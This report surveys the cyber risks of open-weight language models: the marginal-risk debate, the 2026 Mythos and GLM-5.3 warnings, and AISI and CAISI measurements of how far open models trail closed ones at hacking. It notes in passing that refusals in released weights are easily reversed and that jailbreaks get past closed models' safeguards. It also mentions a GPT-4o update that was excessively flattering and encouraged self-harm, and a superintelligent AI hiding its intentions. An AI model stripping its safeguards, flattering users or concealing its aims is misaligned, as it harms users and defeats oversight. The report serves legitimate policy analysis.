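# Cyber Risks of Open-Weight Language Models: The Public Evidence and the Warnings

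## What is an open-weight model, and how could one raise the risk of cyberattack?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The best-known examples are large language models, which produce text and computer code in reply to written requests. Open-weight language models include Meta's Llama series and those of the French company Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek. People can use closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude, only through a website, programming interface or other service the developer controls. Language models that write and analyse code well can also find flaws in it. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about how much making such models freely available helps people who break into computer systems.

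### What a developer releases

A model's parameters, usually called weights, are the numbers that determine what output it calculates from a request. A large model has billions of them. Training, which sets their values, is the expensive part. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computing for Meta's Llama 2 series cost about $6 million. Copying the finished weights costs next to nothing, and fine-tuning them, which means adjusting them with a little further training on new examples, costs far less than training a model from scratch.

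People often loosely call open-weight models "open source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, defines open-source AI more strictly. Developers must share the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Most open-weight models don't meet this definition because their developers keep datasets or training methods private (De Gregorio, 2025, *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*). Ai2, an American non-profit institute, shares more than most developers do about its Olmo models. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) describes how outside researchers used Olmo 3's training data to show that paraphrased copies of test questions can inflate a model's apparent progress, which they could not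 have traced from the weights alone.

For someone planning a break-in, the distinction hardly matters. Weights are enough to run a model and to alter it.

### What the developer loses and the user gains

A company that runs a closed model can monitor what customers ask it, ban accounts, add a filter when someone gets around the old one, or withdraw the model. These measures are safeguards, as is training a model to refuse harmful requests. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI models to show how releasing a model's weights affects safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old one. It couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that was being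 downloaded more than 3 million times a month from the sharing site Hugging Face when the paper was written. OpenAI could stop offering the model, but existing copies would keep working.

Anyone running a private copy of an open-weight model can leave out filters that sit outside the model. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests such models, considers them often easy to reverse. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, describes the resulting risk of misuse as persistent and irreversible.

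In practice, some control over open-weight models is still possible. Many people run them on rented machines, and Kapoor and colleagues note that a specialised hosting company knows which models its customers use, so a developer could arrange some monitoring with it. Large models depend more on commercial data centres than small ones do, which makes legal takedown requests slightly more effective against them. An attacker with suitable hardware can avoid both measures by running the model privately. Closed models have weaknesses too. People trick them with cleverly worded requests ("jailbreaks"), and some developers let customers fine-tune them, which can weaken refusals. But the developer of a closed model can respond quickly to these problems.

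The same features of open-weight models also benefit users. A hospital can run a model on patient records without sending them to anyone. A company can adapt a model to its own work and pay only for the computing. A laboratory can repeat an experiment next year on exactly the same model, whereas developers of closed models regularly retire theirs. But a developer cannot offer the hospital that privacy without also letting criminals hide their requests.

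### From a flaw to valuable data

Many attacks depend on a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its setup that an attacker could use. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, lists more than a dozen definitions of *vulnerability*, and many of them cover weak procedures and controls as well as bugs in code. An exploit is the working code or steps that use a vulnerability to gain unauthorised access or control.

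A zero-day is a vulnerability for which no fix exists, usually because the software's maker does not know of it. Definitions vary, however. NIST's entry for *zero day attack* requires only that the vulnerability was previously unknown, while *Improving Definitions of Common Terms*, from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, lists competing senses, one based on the maker's ignorance and another on the lack of a fix. An N-day is a vulnerability that has been publicly disclosed or has a fix, but persists on systems whose owners have not updated. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming publicly visible and reaching users. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, an Anthropic study by Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), found that the company's strongest model at the time could build some working exploits within that gap.

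Xiao and colleagues caution that making a program crash on demand proves that an attacker has located the flaw, but not that they have a working exploit. To use an exploit in a campaign, the attacker still has to find targets, get the exploit to them and avoid detection.

A common scheme from the defence company Lockheed Martin, the Cyberattack Chain, divides the work into seven stages:

1. Reconnaissance: the attacker studies the target.
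2. Weaponisation: the attacker prepares the tools.
3. Delivery: the tools reach the target.
4. Exploitation: the attacker uses a flaw to run them.
5. Installation: the attacker secures a lasting foothold.
6. Command and control: the attacker opens a channel for sending instructions.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker does what they came for, such as copying a customer database.

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) used this scheme to ask where AI would most reduce the time, money or skill an attack takes. They analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and looked for bottlenecks, the stages that demand the most of these resources. A model that removes a bottleneck may let people complete attacks they could never have finished before, while one that speeds up an easy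 stage changes little. They also found that testers had concentrated on exploitation and neglected how attackers do reconnaissance, evade detection and keep a foothold. A year later, in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) criticised existing tests for leaving out command and control and the linking of several exploits.

A cyber range comes closer to testing a whole attack by having a model attempt multiple steps on a simulated network. "The Last Ones", a range that AISI uses, has 32 steps across roughly 20 machines and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones leading to the removal of data from a protected internal database. In mid-2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's closed Opus 4.6 as far as step 11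 and then stalled, well short of the database. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. Even a completed run would not have proved that the model could steal data from a well-defended company, because the range has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

Long chains of steps are hard because errors compound, but they may not stay hard. Suppose a model gets each of 32 steps right 90 per cent of the time, and each step succeeds or fails independently. It finishes the chain about 3 per cent of the time (0.9³² ≈ 0.034). At 99 per cent reliability per step, it finishes 72 per cent of the time. A modest gain at each step can therefore make whole attacks feasible rather suddenly. Attackers may not need a high success rate anyway. Zhuo and colleagues argue that criminals who can try thousands of targets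 at almost no cost will tolerate constant failure. At 3 per cent, a hundred attempts would still produce about three successes, provided nobody notices the failures and raises the alarm.

A language model only produces text. The harness, the software around it, turns that text into commands, feeds back the results, keeps a memory and lets the model try again. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* treats capability as a property of the model and harness together: a strong model can do badly on long tasks without stable tools and memory, and a more modest one can be more dependable in a good harness. On "The Last Ones", the harness supplied standard security-testing tools, condensed the record of long sessions and allowed up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Any test a developer runs before release is therefore provisional,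 because anyone can later run the weights in a better harness.

### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is the extra success, speed or scale an attacker gains from a model. Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish capability uplift, which lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which means more attacks or faster ones. In early 2025 they thought AI mainly added speed and scale. The model they tested, an experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash, solved 11 of 50 challenges, and models have improved considerably since.

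A randomised trial is the most direct way to measure uplift in people. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND gave AI tools to half of 157 participants and set everyone chains of hacking tasks. On the easiest chain, AI access raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants. But the estimates for completing whole chains were generally not statistically significant, and nearly everyone failed the harder chains with or without AI. Novices gained most on the first questions.

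That finding was about 2025 models and soon became outdated. Four weeks after the finding appeared, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) concluded that, as of April 2026, AI had made offensive skills much more widely available, even to people without special expertise.

The trial compared people who had AI with people who didn't. Deciding whether to release a model's weights requires a different comparison, between the risk with the release and the risk that existing tools, knowledge and models already pose. Researchers call the added risk marginal risk. It can be large, because "marginal" here means additional.

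Kapoor and colleagues gave the idea its best-known form in February 2024, adapting a method from computer security. Their framework has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add.
5. Ask how easily new defences could meet the addition.
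6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues assessed one cyber threat, the automated search for vulnerabilities, and judged the marginal risk from open models to be low. Attackers already had automated tools for this, some of them free. Defenders could run the same tools first, and could pay outsiders to report flaws. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search with open models. They also doubted that the developer of a closed model could reliably spot the misuse, since a criminal hunting for flaws looks much like a security engineer doing the same. Using the same six steps, they reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images faked from photographs of real people.

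Kapoor and colleagues' conclusion about cyber risk depended on three stated assumptions: defenders would keep better access to the best tools, they would invest in using them, and better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attackers and defenders. All three can be tested, and models have improved for more than two years since. Kapoor and colleagues also warned that malware needs its own analysis, and that the framework provides no way to weigh a release's benefits against its risks.

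The US government took up the idea the same year. An executive order from President Biden had called for a report on open weights, and the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) in July after receiving 332 public comments. To count a risk as marginal, the agency required that open models pose more of it than closed models, that they pose more of it than other technology, such as search engines or smaller models, and that future releases add to the risk from models already in circulation, because no policy can recall those.

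NTIA found that the marginal risk of cyberattack was unclear and likely to vary with the type of attack and the attacker's skill. It thought there was too little evidence to either justify restrictions or permanently rule them out, so it recommended monitoring instead. One thing to monitor was the capability lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one. In July 2026, AISI estimated this lag at four to seven months for hacking tasks. NTIA acknowledged that monitoring might show a model to be dangerous only after its weights were public, because researchers mostly study models that have already been released.

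Comparing each new model only with those already in circulation can hide a cumulative rise in risk. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace et al. (2026) describe how OpenAI's researchers made this sort of comparison for gpt-oss. They trained the model on practice hacking challenges to increase its cyber risk, found that it still fell short of OpenAI's closed o3, and concluded that releasing it would add little new harm. That is a sensible test of one model. But according to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, some companies now measure risk against their competitors' models, and their policies allow weaker safeguards if a rival has already released something similar with less protection. If ten releases each raise attackers' success by 5 per cent over the last, together they raise it by 63 per cent, yet every developer could truthfully report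 a small marginal risk. NTIA had already written that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

### A worked comparison

Suppose a criminal group of modest skill tries to break into 200 small firms a month. The figures in this example are made up, and only the difference between them matters.

| What the group uses | Successful break-ins a month |
|---|---|
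| Search engine and existing tools | 2 |
| Closed model, safeguards working | 4 |
| Closed model, safeguards evaded | 10 |
| Open-weight model, some months behind | 7 |

With a search engine and free tools, the group reads public notices about flaws and gets stuck wherever the work needs an expert. The closed model helps with requests that look innocent and refuses others, and its developer eventually bans the group's accounts. The open-weight model is weaker than the closed one, but nobody can ban the group from using it.

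Analysts who agree on the facts can still report different figures for the open-weight model's uplift, because the figure depends on what they compare the model with. The model adds five break-ins compared with the search engine, and three compared with a closed model with working safeguards. If the group can evade those safeguards, it will prefer the closed model, and the release adds none. If an older open-weight model already allowed six break-ins, the new one adds one.

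The figure in every row would also fall if the firms updated faster, and the difference would return to three if the closed developer shut its loophole. The table also counts only one group. If open weights drew in twenty newcomers who could never have kept an account with a closed service, and each managed one break-in a month, their combined break-ins would exceed any difference between the rows.

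## What do the warnings about open-weight models claim, and what do their critics answer?

Most people who warn about open-weight models are worried about more than a small rise in break-ins. Some expect a disaster, while others expect a few difficult and expensive years for anyone who runs computers. People on both sides of the argument tend not to separate these two predictions, which makes it hard to say who has been right.

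### From GPT-2 to Mythos

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write passable paragraphs, and held back the full version's weights because it feared misuse, chiefly disinformation. It released them that November. People grew worried again after GPT-4 came out in 2023. OpenAI did not release its weights, but people feared what would happen once open models caught up with it, particularly in biology.

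Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has helped train Ai2's Olmo models, describes both episodes as alarms that came and went in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* (Interconnects, April 2026). But he concedes that hacking is a more tangible danger than the hypothetical ones of 2023, and that open image generators crossed a line long ago by making it easy to fake sexual pictures of real people.

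The third wave began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic published *Project Glasswing* (2026). It described Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic did not plan to make generally available. According to Anthropic, AI models could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The company said Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, nearly all of them without human steering, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic gave access to the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their software first.

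Anthropic expected such capabilities to spread before long, "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely", and wrote that the fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". It warned that attacks of all kinds could become much more frequent and destructive, but also saw reason for optimism, because a model that finds flaws can help fix them. Anthropic did not mention open-weight models in the announcement, and it was mostly commentators who connected the warning to them. Capabilities can also spread through theft or a rival's closed service.

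Outsiders could check little of this at the time. *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a post on the security blog Schneier on Security, predicted major consequences but noted that the lack of detail had angered many observers. Anthropic withheld details because maintainers had patched only about 1 per cent of the flaws, and publishing the rest would have helped attackers.

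### Disaster or disruption

Rob Wiblin (2026) used the strongest language, in *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode recorded two days after the announcement. He called Mythos the first AI model that would cause "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained it. He also said that a revolution in cybersecurity, "an apocalypse, some might say", had arrived in months rather than the years people had expected. The disaster he described depends on attackers having had Mythos in April, when nearly all of those flaws were still unpatched.

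The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #2*, thought Anthropic's restriction on Mythos was necessary and wrote of "very real catastrophic cybersecurity threats". He bases his argument on the difference between finding a flaw and exploiting it. In one of Anthropic's tests, its previous best model, Opus 4.6, turned flaws into working exploits less than 1 per cent of the time, while Mythos did so 72 per cent of the time. Mowshowitz argues that defenders could have used the older model to find many bugs, but attackers could not have used it to exploit them on a similar scale.

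In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners it was adding, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. That figure reflects how widely people depend on the software, not how likely such an attack is or how badly each person would suffer.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a milder prediction in August in *The Defender's Window*. He wrote that companies had released open-weight models with hacking abilities "only a few months behind the frontier", and that the next one, due at the end of the month, seemed likely to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He linked to the launch page of GLM-5.3, made by the Chinese company Zhipu AI, which trades abroad as Z.ai. Brockman gave a date but didn't say what would count as a significant acceleration or how anyone would measure it, though The Next Web's *Greg Brockman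 says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills* called the prediction specific and dated. In the same post, Brockman argued that companies that act decisively could make the internet more secure than ever.

An open letter that OpenAI and Anthropic backed that month gave a darker warning. Its signatories expected many hacking threats against hospitals, water treatment plants and other critical infrastructure, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*. They did not say these systems would fail, and they blamed cheap AI hacking tools in general.

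Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, in June 2026. Shortly afterward, Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers no longer had to choose between a capable model and a private one. A criminal who hacked with a closed model left a log of his methods and targets on the developer's servers, even if the model did everything he asked. GLM-5.2 was capable enough for long hacking tasks and could run privately on eight H200s, a powerful type of AI chip. Saxe expected a black market in private model hosting to develop alongside the existing ones in malware and stolen passwords, and thought attackers would probably learn to automate much of their work within the year.

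About two weeks later, in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), Saxe argued that catastrophe was not imminent. He had seen no sudden change in the pattern of attacks, and he wanted American companies to release stronger open-weight models. This is consistent with his earlier post, because he thinks attackers will get these tools whatever anyone does, so the outcome depends on how fast defenders adopt them. He accepts that stronger releases would also help attackers, but he is more worried about a world that runs its servers on models Beijing indirectly controls.

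Tom Uren (2026) reached a similar view in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, after the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of attacks. He thought open-weight models already made expert hackers faster, though nobody could simply ask one to run a whole campaign. He called keeping dangerous models away from bad actors an "unwinnable battle" and wanted governments to focus on improving security.

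In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that disruption is tolerable because people would see it happening and could respond, even though criminals with open models might do billions of dollars of damage. He contrasts this with a takeover by a superintelligent AI, which would try to hide its intentions until it was ready to strike.

### Lambert's objections in April

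Within days of the Mythos announcement, an argument spread that the world's software would not be secure by the time an open-weight model had the same ability. Lambert replied that the people making this argument were treating several uncertain things as one.

One objection to the warnings is that the people giving them treated the lag between open and closed models as fixed. Lambert expected the best open-weight models to fall further behind in general ability. He put the usual delay at 6 to 18 months and called it a blessing, because it lets people watch a new capability in closed laboratories before everyone has it. But the objection is weaker for hacking, because he guessed that most hacking skill comes from being extremely good at code, and he expected open models to keep up in coding since so much code is public.

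Lambert also thought people were confusing weights with a working system. Running a model like Mythos also takes a good harness and a lot of computing power. He guessed that a model with 8 trillion parameters would need roughly 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at about $10,000 a day, and might still run slowly. He warned readers not to treat these figures as fact. Far fewer people can afford that than can download a file. He thought a release would give the best attackers better tools without giving every teenager on the internet the same capability.

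Ten thousand dollars a day is $3.65 million a year, which a government could afford but a teenager could not. The estimate also assumes that an open-weight model must be as large as Mythos to be as dangerous. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* puts GLM-5.3 at 753 billion parameters, less than a tenth of Lambert's figure. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by further training GLM-5.2 without changing the architecture, so the eight chips that Saxe mentioned should run it too. At Lambert's rate of roughly $100 per chip per day, eight chips would cost about $800 a day, or somewhat more because the H200 is the more expensive chip.

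Finally, he argued that a worry about one skill cannot justify a ban on open models in general. A country that imposed one, he said, would lose its influence over the technology, and another country would become its centre. He also disliked having to rely on a single private company to judge the security of the world's infrastructure, and thought that open models close to Mythos's level would help outsiders assess the danger. *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (Lambert and Xu, 2026), which he co-wrote that June, develops the case against a ban.

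The programmer antirez, who created the Redis database, argued that the real risk is a leak of a closed model's weights. He said developers release open models after testing them and after comparable closed models have been available for some time, while one person with access and bad intentions could leak a closed model without that delay. This is a reason to improve security at closed laboratories, but it doesn't make a deliberate release any safer.

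Lambert allowed that releasing weights might become "morally grey" once models are good enough at hacking. Before deciding, he wanted to know, among other things, whether open models were really keeping pace at hacking and how much software defenders could repair during their months of private access.

### "Fine", and then less sure

Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 around the end of August. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in the Anthropic study *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the models Anthropic had predicted in April "have now arrived". They judged that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increased what malicious actors could do, but noted that defenders could use the model too.

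Lambert answered on 6 October with a post called "The cyber risk discourse is broken". He accepted that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold associated with Mythos, but observed that anyone had been able to download it for over a month and there was little public evidence that much had changed. He argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos itself as an open-weight model in April. He expected a clear increase in incidents and thought a leak would have been bad for society, but he saw this as an acceleration of existing trouble rather than the leap others had seen. He wrote that those issuing the warnings had in effect made a falsifiable prediction, and that it looked set to fail.

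A month is a short time to test such a prediction. In *GLM-5.3*, a summary of the post for the web host Donweb, Ariel Blanco (2026) points out that an attack can happen without anyone tracing it to a particular model. Blanco also reports that Lambert admitted to having much to learn about the security industry and expected the true answer to take years. Circumstances had also changed since April. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, Glasswing partners had spent more than four months using Mythos to look for flaws, and had found over 10,000 by Fasano and colleagues' count. A quiet September could mean that the April warnings were exaggerated or that people heeded them.

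A run of critical vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks in October earned the month the name "Black October". By 25 October, Lambert and his co-host Florian Brand were asking whether they had been wrong, in the podcast episode *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (2026). On 30 October, Lambert partly revised his position in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). He wrote that he largely stood by his October post but was nervous about it. He expected an expensive, forced change in how the whole industry works with software, and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for it. People who already expected turbulence might call that fine, but others would find the word too weak. He also gave more credit to those in the AI safety community who had spoken of a new era of instability.

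Lambert stood by his complaint about exaggeration, citing Wiblin's "actual disaster" and Anthropic's "could be severe", although the second is much more cautious. He thought Mowshowitz had been more reasonable in another April post, which predicted that attackers with Mythos would have "a cornucopia of zero-day exploits" and that chaos would result. Lambert wrote that the chaos had so far been confined to those who run large digital products.

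In *AI #192* (2026), published the day before Lambert's revision, Mowshowitz agreed that there had been no major damage that month. But he attributed this to luck, because security testers and well-meaning hackers had carried out most of the important hacks, and he did not expect that luck to last.

### What each side stands to gain

Anthropic and OpenAI sell models that open-weight competitors undercut on price. Once their free credits ran out, Glasswing participants paid Anthropic $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview. Z.ai charges $1.40 and $4.40 for GLM-5.3. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI both warned of a "narrowing window" for defenders and introduced a specialised security model for approved customers. Brockman recommended OpenAI's products in his warning, though he told readers that competitors'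 products would also do. In July 2026 Lawfare relayed a claim that leading American laboratories or their allies lobby the Trump administration every three to five months to ban open-weight models. The claim comes from one anonymous source, whom Axios described as close to the administration. The flyingpenguin blog post *The Boy That Cried Mythos* takes suspicion of the companies' motives furthest, dismissing the threat as marketing and Glasswing as an attempt at regulatory capture.

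Withholding Mythos from general release also cost Anthropic revenue. Wiblin guessed that a general release would have raised the company's annualised revenue from $30 billion to hundreds of billions. A cynic could answer that describing a model as too dangerous to sell is good publicity for a company that filed to go public six months later.

The independent commentators who warn about open weights have no model to sell, but they already held views that the warnings support. Mowshowitz regards Mythos as a step towards AI that threatens human existence, and Wiblin's podcast has long treated that danger as a priority. Someone who holds that view has reason to see a hacking model as the first confirmation of it. Lambert's career and newsletter, meanwhile, depend on open models. DeepLearning.AI's article suggested that alarm about open weights may exceed the threat, and ended by urging developers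 to keep releasing new models. Z.ai advertised GLM-5.3 by citing its scores at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

### Six claims that evidence can test

Most of the dispute is about six separate claims. The first four could all be true and the fifth still false if defenders repaired their systems quickly enough.

1. Open-weight models match the closed models that people considered dangerous. Fasano and colleagues hold that GLM-5.3 is in the same class as Mythos Preview at building exploits. A fair comparison gives both models the same tasks, harness and budget.

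2. The capability lag is short. Brockman's "few months" and Lambert's 6 to 18 months sound further apart than they may be, because Brockman meant hacking and Lambert meant capabilities in general.

3. Safeguards on open-weight models do not hold. Saxe thought that training GLM-5.2 to agree to any request should be trivial. The case for keeping models closed also needs the reverse to be true of closed models, and Uren shares Kapoor and colleagues' doubt that developers can reliably spot criminal hacking.

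4. Novices gain greatly. Anthropic reported that engineers with no formal security training had asked Mythos for an exploit in the evening and found a working one the next morning. They were still engineers at an AI company. Lambert and Uren expected the main gains to go to people who already know how to hack.

5. Severe harm follows release. To test this, someone has to say how much harm counts as severe, by when, and how to trace it to an open-weight model. Neither Wiblin's "disaster" nor Lambert's "fine" came with a threshold. OpenAI complicated the matter in its April 2026 action plan on cybersecurity by pointing out that attackers can do real harm with mid-tier models, so an attack that uses AI need not owe anything to the newest release.

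6. Foreign developers are careless. In practice this means Chinese ones. Fasano and colleagues wrote that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 without meaningful safeguards. Z.ai described several layers of protection and held the weights back for about two weeks of safety testing. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying a release, as *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reported.

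## How far behind closed models are open-weight models at hacking tasks?

Published estimates from 2026 put open-weight models between about four months and more than a year behind closed models at hacking tasks. Comparisons that use the same hacking tests for both mostly give a gap of four to eight months. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what people measured.

### Calculating the lag

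Capability lag is a subtraction:

lag = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the first closed model with a comparable score

Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, did about as well on AISI's short hacking tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which had come out in February. In *Import AI 465* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the gap at 4.3 months, which implies that he counts from the first week of February.

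Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depend on which tests are used, how close two scores must be to count as comparable, and which day counts as a model's release date. For GLM-5.2, changing only the tests moves AISI's estimate from four months to nearly seven.

AISI cares about the lag because it treats it as time to prepare. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use those months to find and fix flaws before anyone can download a similar model that lacks the same safeguards.

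### Seventy short tasks

In its July 2026 study, AISI compared closed models with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, chosen because each was a candidate for the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out. Most of the evidence comes from 70 short tasks that each test a single skill, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, attacking websites, breaking weak cryptography or working out what a compiled program does. AISI sorts the tasks by how much experience a person would need to complete them.

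| Level | Typical experience | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little security work | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

Each model got five attempts at every task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 performed about as well at all four levels as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both about four months older. V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, five months older. The match at expert level is the least certain because that level has only eight tasks, each worth 12.5 percentage points.

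AISI used 70 of the 96 tasks in its full suite so that it could compare the results with those of older models. When it ran all 96 with 50 million tokens per task, the open-weight models still matched the same closed models, so the smaller task set and tight token limit probably did not produce the result.

Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 lagged by 6 to 10 months in AISI's internal tests. The newer figure of 4 to 7 months suggests that the lag shrank, even though closed models improved quickly up to February 2026. But the newer figure is based on only two models, and the ranges overlap at 6 to 7 months, so the two figures are not enough to establish a trend.

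### A longer attack and a longer lag

The study's other part used cyber ranges, chiefly "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model seven months older that was not among the best at hacking even when new. V4-Pro's lag on this range must therefore be at least seven months, and the headline figure of 4 to 7 months is too low for this model.

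GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model. It was about four months behind closed models over the first third of the attack, before it stalled, and fell further behind only later.

Small differences in reliability could explain this, because errors compound over a long chain of steps. Seventy short tasks would hardly distinguish a model that gets 95 per cent of single steps right from one that gets 97 per cent, but over 20 linked steps the first would finish 36 per cent of the time and the second 54 per cent. Clark suspects a broader problem, that open-weight models can look strong on the surface but generalise less well than closed ones and lack what people in the industry call "big model smell".

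AISI is less confident in the range result than in the short-task result, because it cannot tell why a model stalls and has so few ranges that one awkward step can add months to a model's measured lag. Its other ranges did give broadly similar results. The study probably also slightly understates the abilities of both open-weight models, because AISI made no special effort to get the best out of them.

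### What the runs cost

AISI gave each model the same number of tokens, but the cost of those tokens varied widely between models. It calculated the costs from each developer's advertised prices.

| Test | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One 100-million-token run on "The Last Ones" | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46; V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| One short task | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
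| One short task | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | V4-Pro: $0.28 |

The figures for short tasks cover only tasks that both models in the pair solved every time. AISI rented the open-weight models from other hosts, so its own bills may have differed. Someone who runs the weights on their own chips pays for hardware and electricity instead.

For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could buy about 70 runs of V4-Pro. The extra runs would help a great deal on tasks that V4-Pro solves only occasionally, so a test that gave each model the same dollar budget would probably find a shorter lag on those tasks. Extra runs would not help on tasks where every run stalls at the same step.

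### CAISI's results

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, also examined GLM-5.2. It downloaded the weights and ran them on servers it rented. To measure the American models' full ability, it switched off the safeguards that sit outside the models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports scores on two main hacking benchmarks.

ExploitBench uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model receives the flawed version and the official fix, and earns more points for building a more powerful exploit. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4 per cent of the available points, compared with 38.1 for Opus 4.8, 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 57.2 for Mythos Preview. The other benchmark uses hacking puzzles from a training platform at Arizona State University. GLM-5.2 solved 39.3 per cent of them, compared with 48.4 for Opus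 4.8, 65.6 for Mythos Preview and 70.5 for GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview led on ExploitBench and GPT-5.5 led on the puzzles, so the order of the closed models depends on the test.

To turn such scores into a single level of ability, CAISI used item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare students who have answered different questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is:

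p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best explain all the results together, including those from two older hacking benchmarks. It reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. If one model solves half the tasks of a certain difficulty, a model 400 points stronger should solve ten in eleven.

By this measure, GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which again gives a lag of about four months. This is the best-supported lag for any single open-weight model, because AISI and CAISI agreed despite using different tasks, budgets and scoring methods. It applies to fairly short tasks, though, as CAISI's assessment did not include a cyber range.

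Two runs of the same benchmark can also give different scores. When the two institutes tested another Chinese model together later in July, they gave GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score as 24 per cent. CAISI had reported 21.4 per cent, with a standard error of 0.9 percentage points. The difference is nearly three standard errors, so the set-up or the scoring had probably changed.

### Is hacking ahead of general ability or behind it?

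Lambert expected open-weight models to keep up in coding and hacking while falling further behind overall. CAISI's results fit that. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 as about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, so GLM-5.2 was about six months behind overall but only four in hacking.

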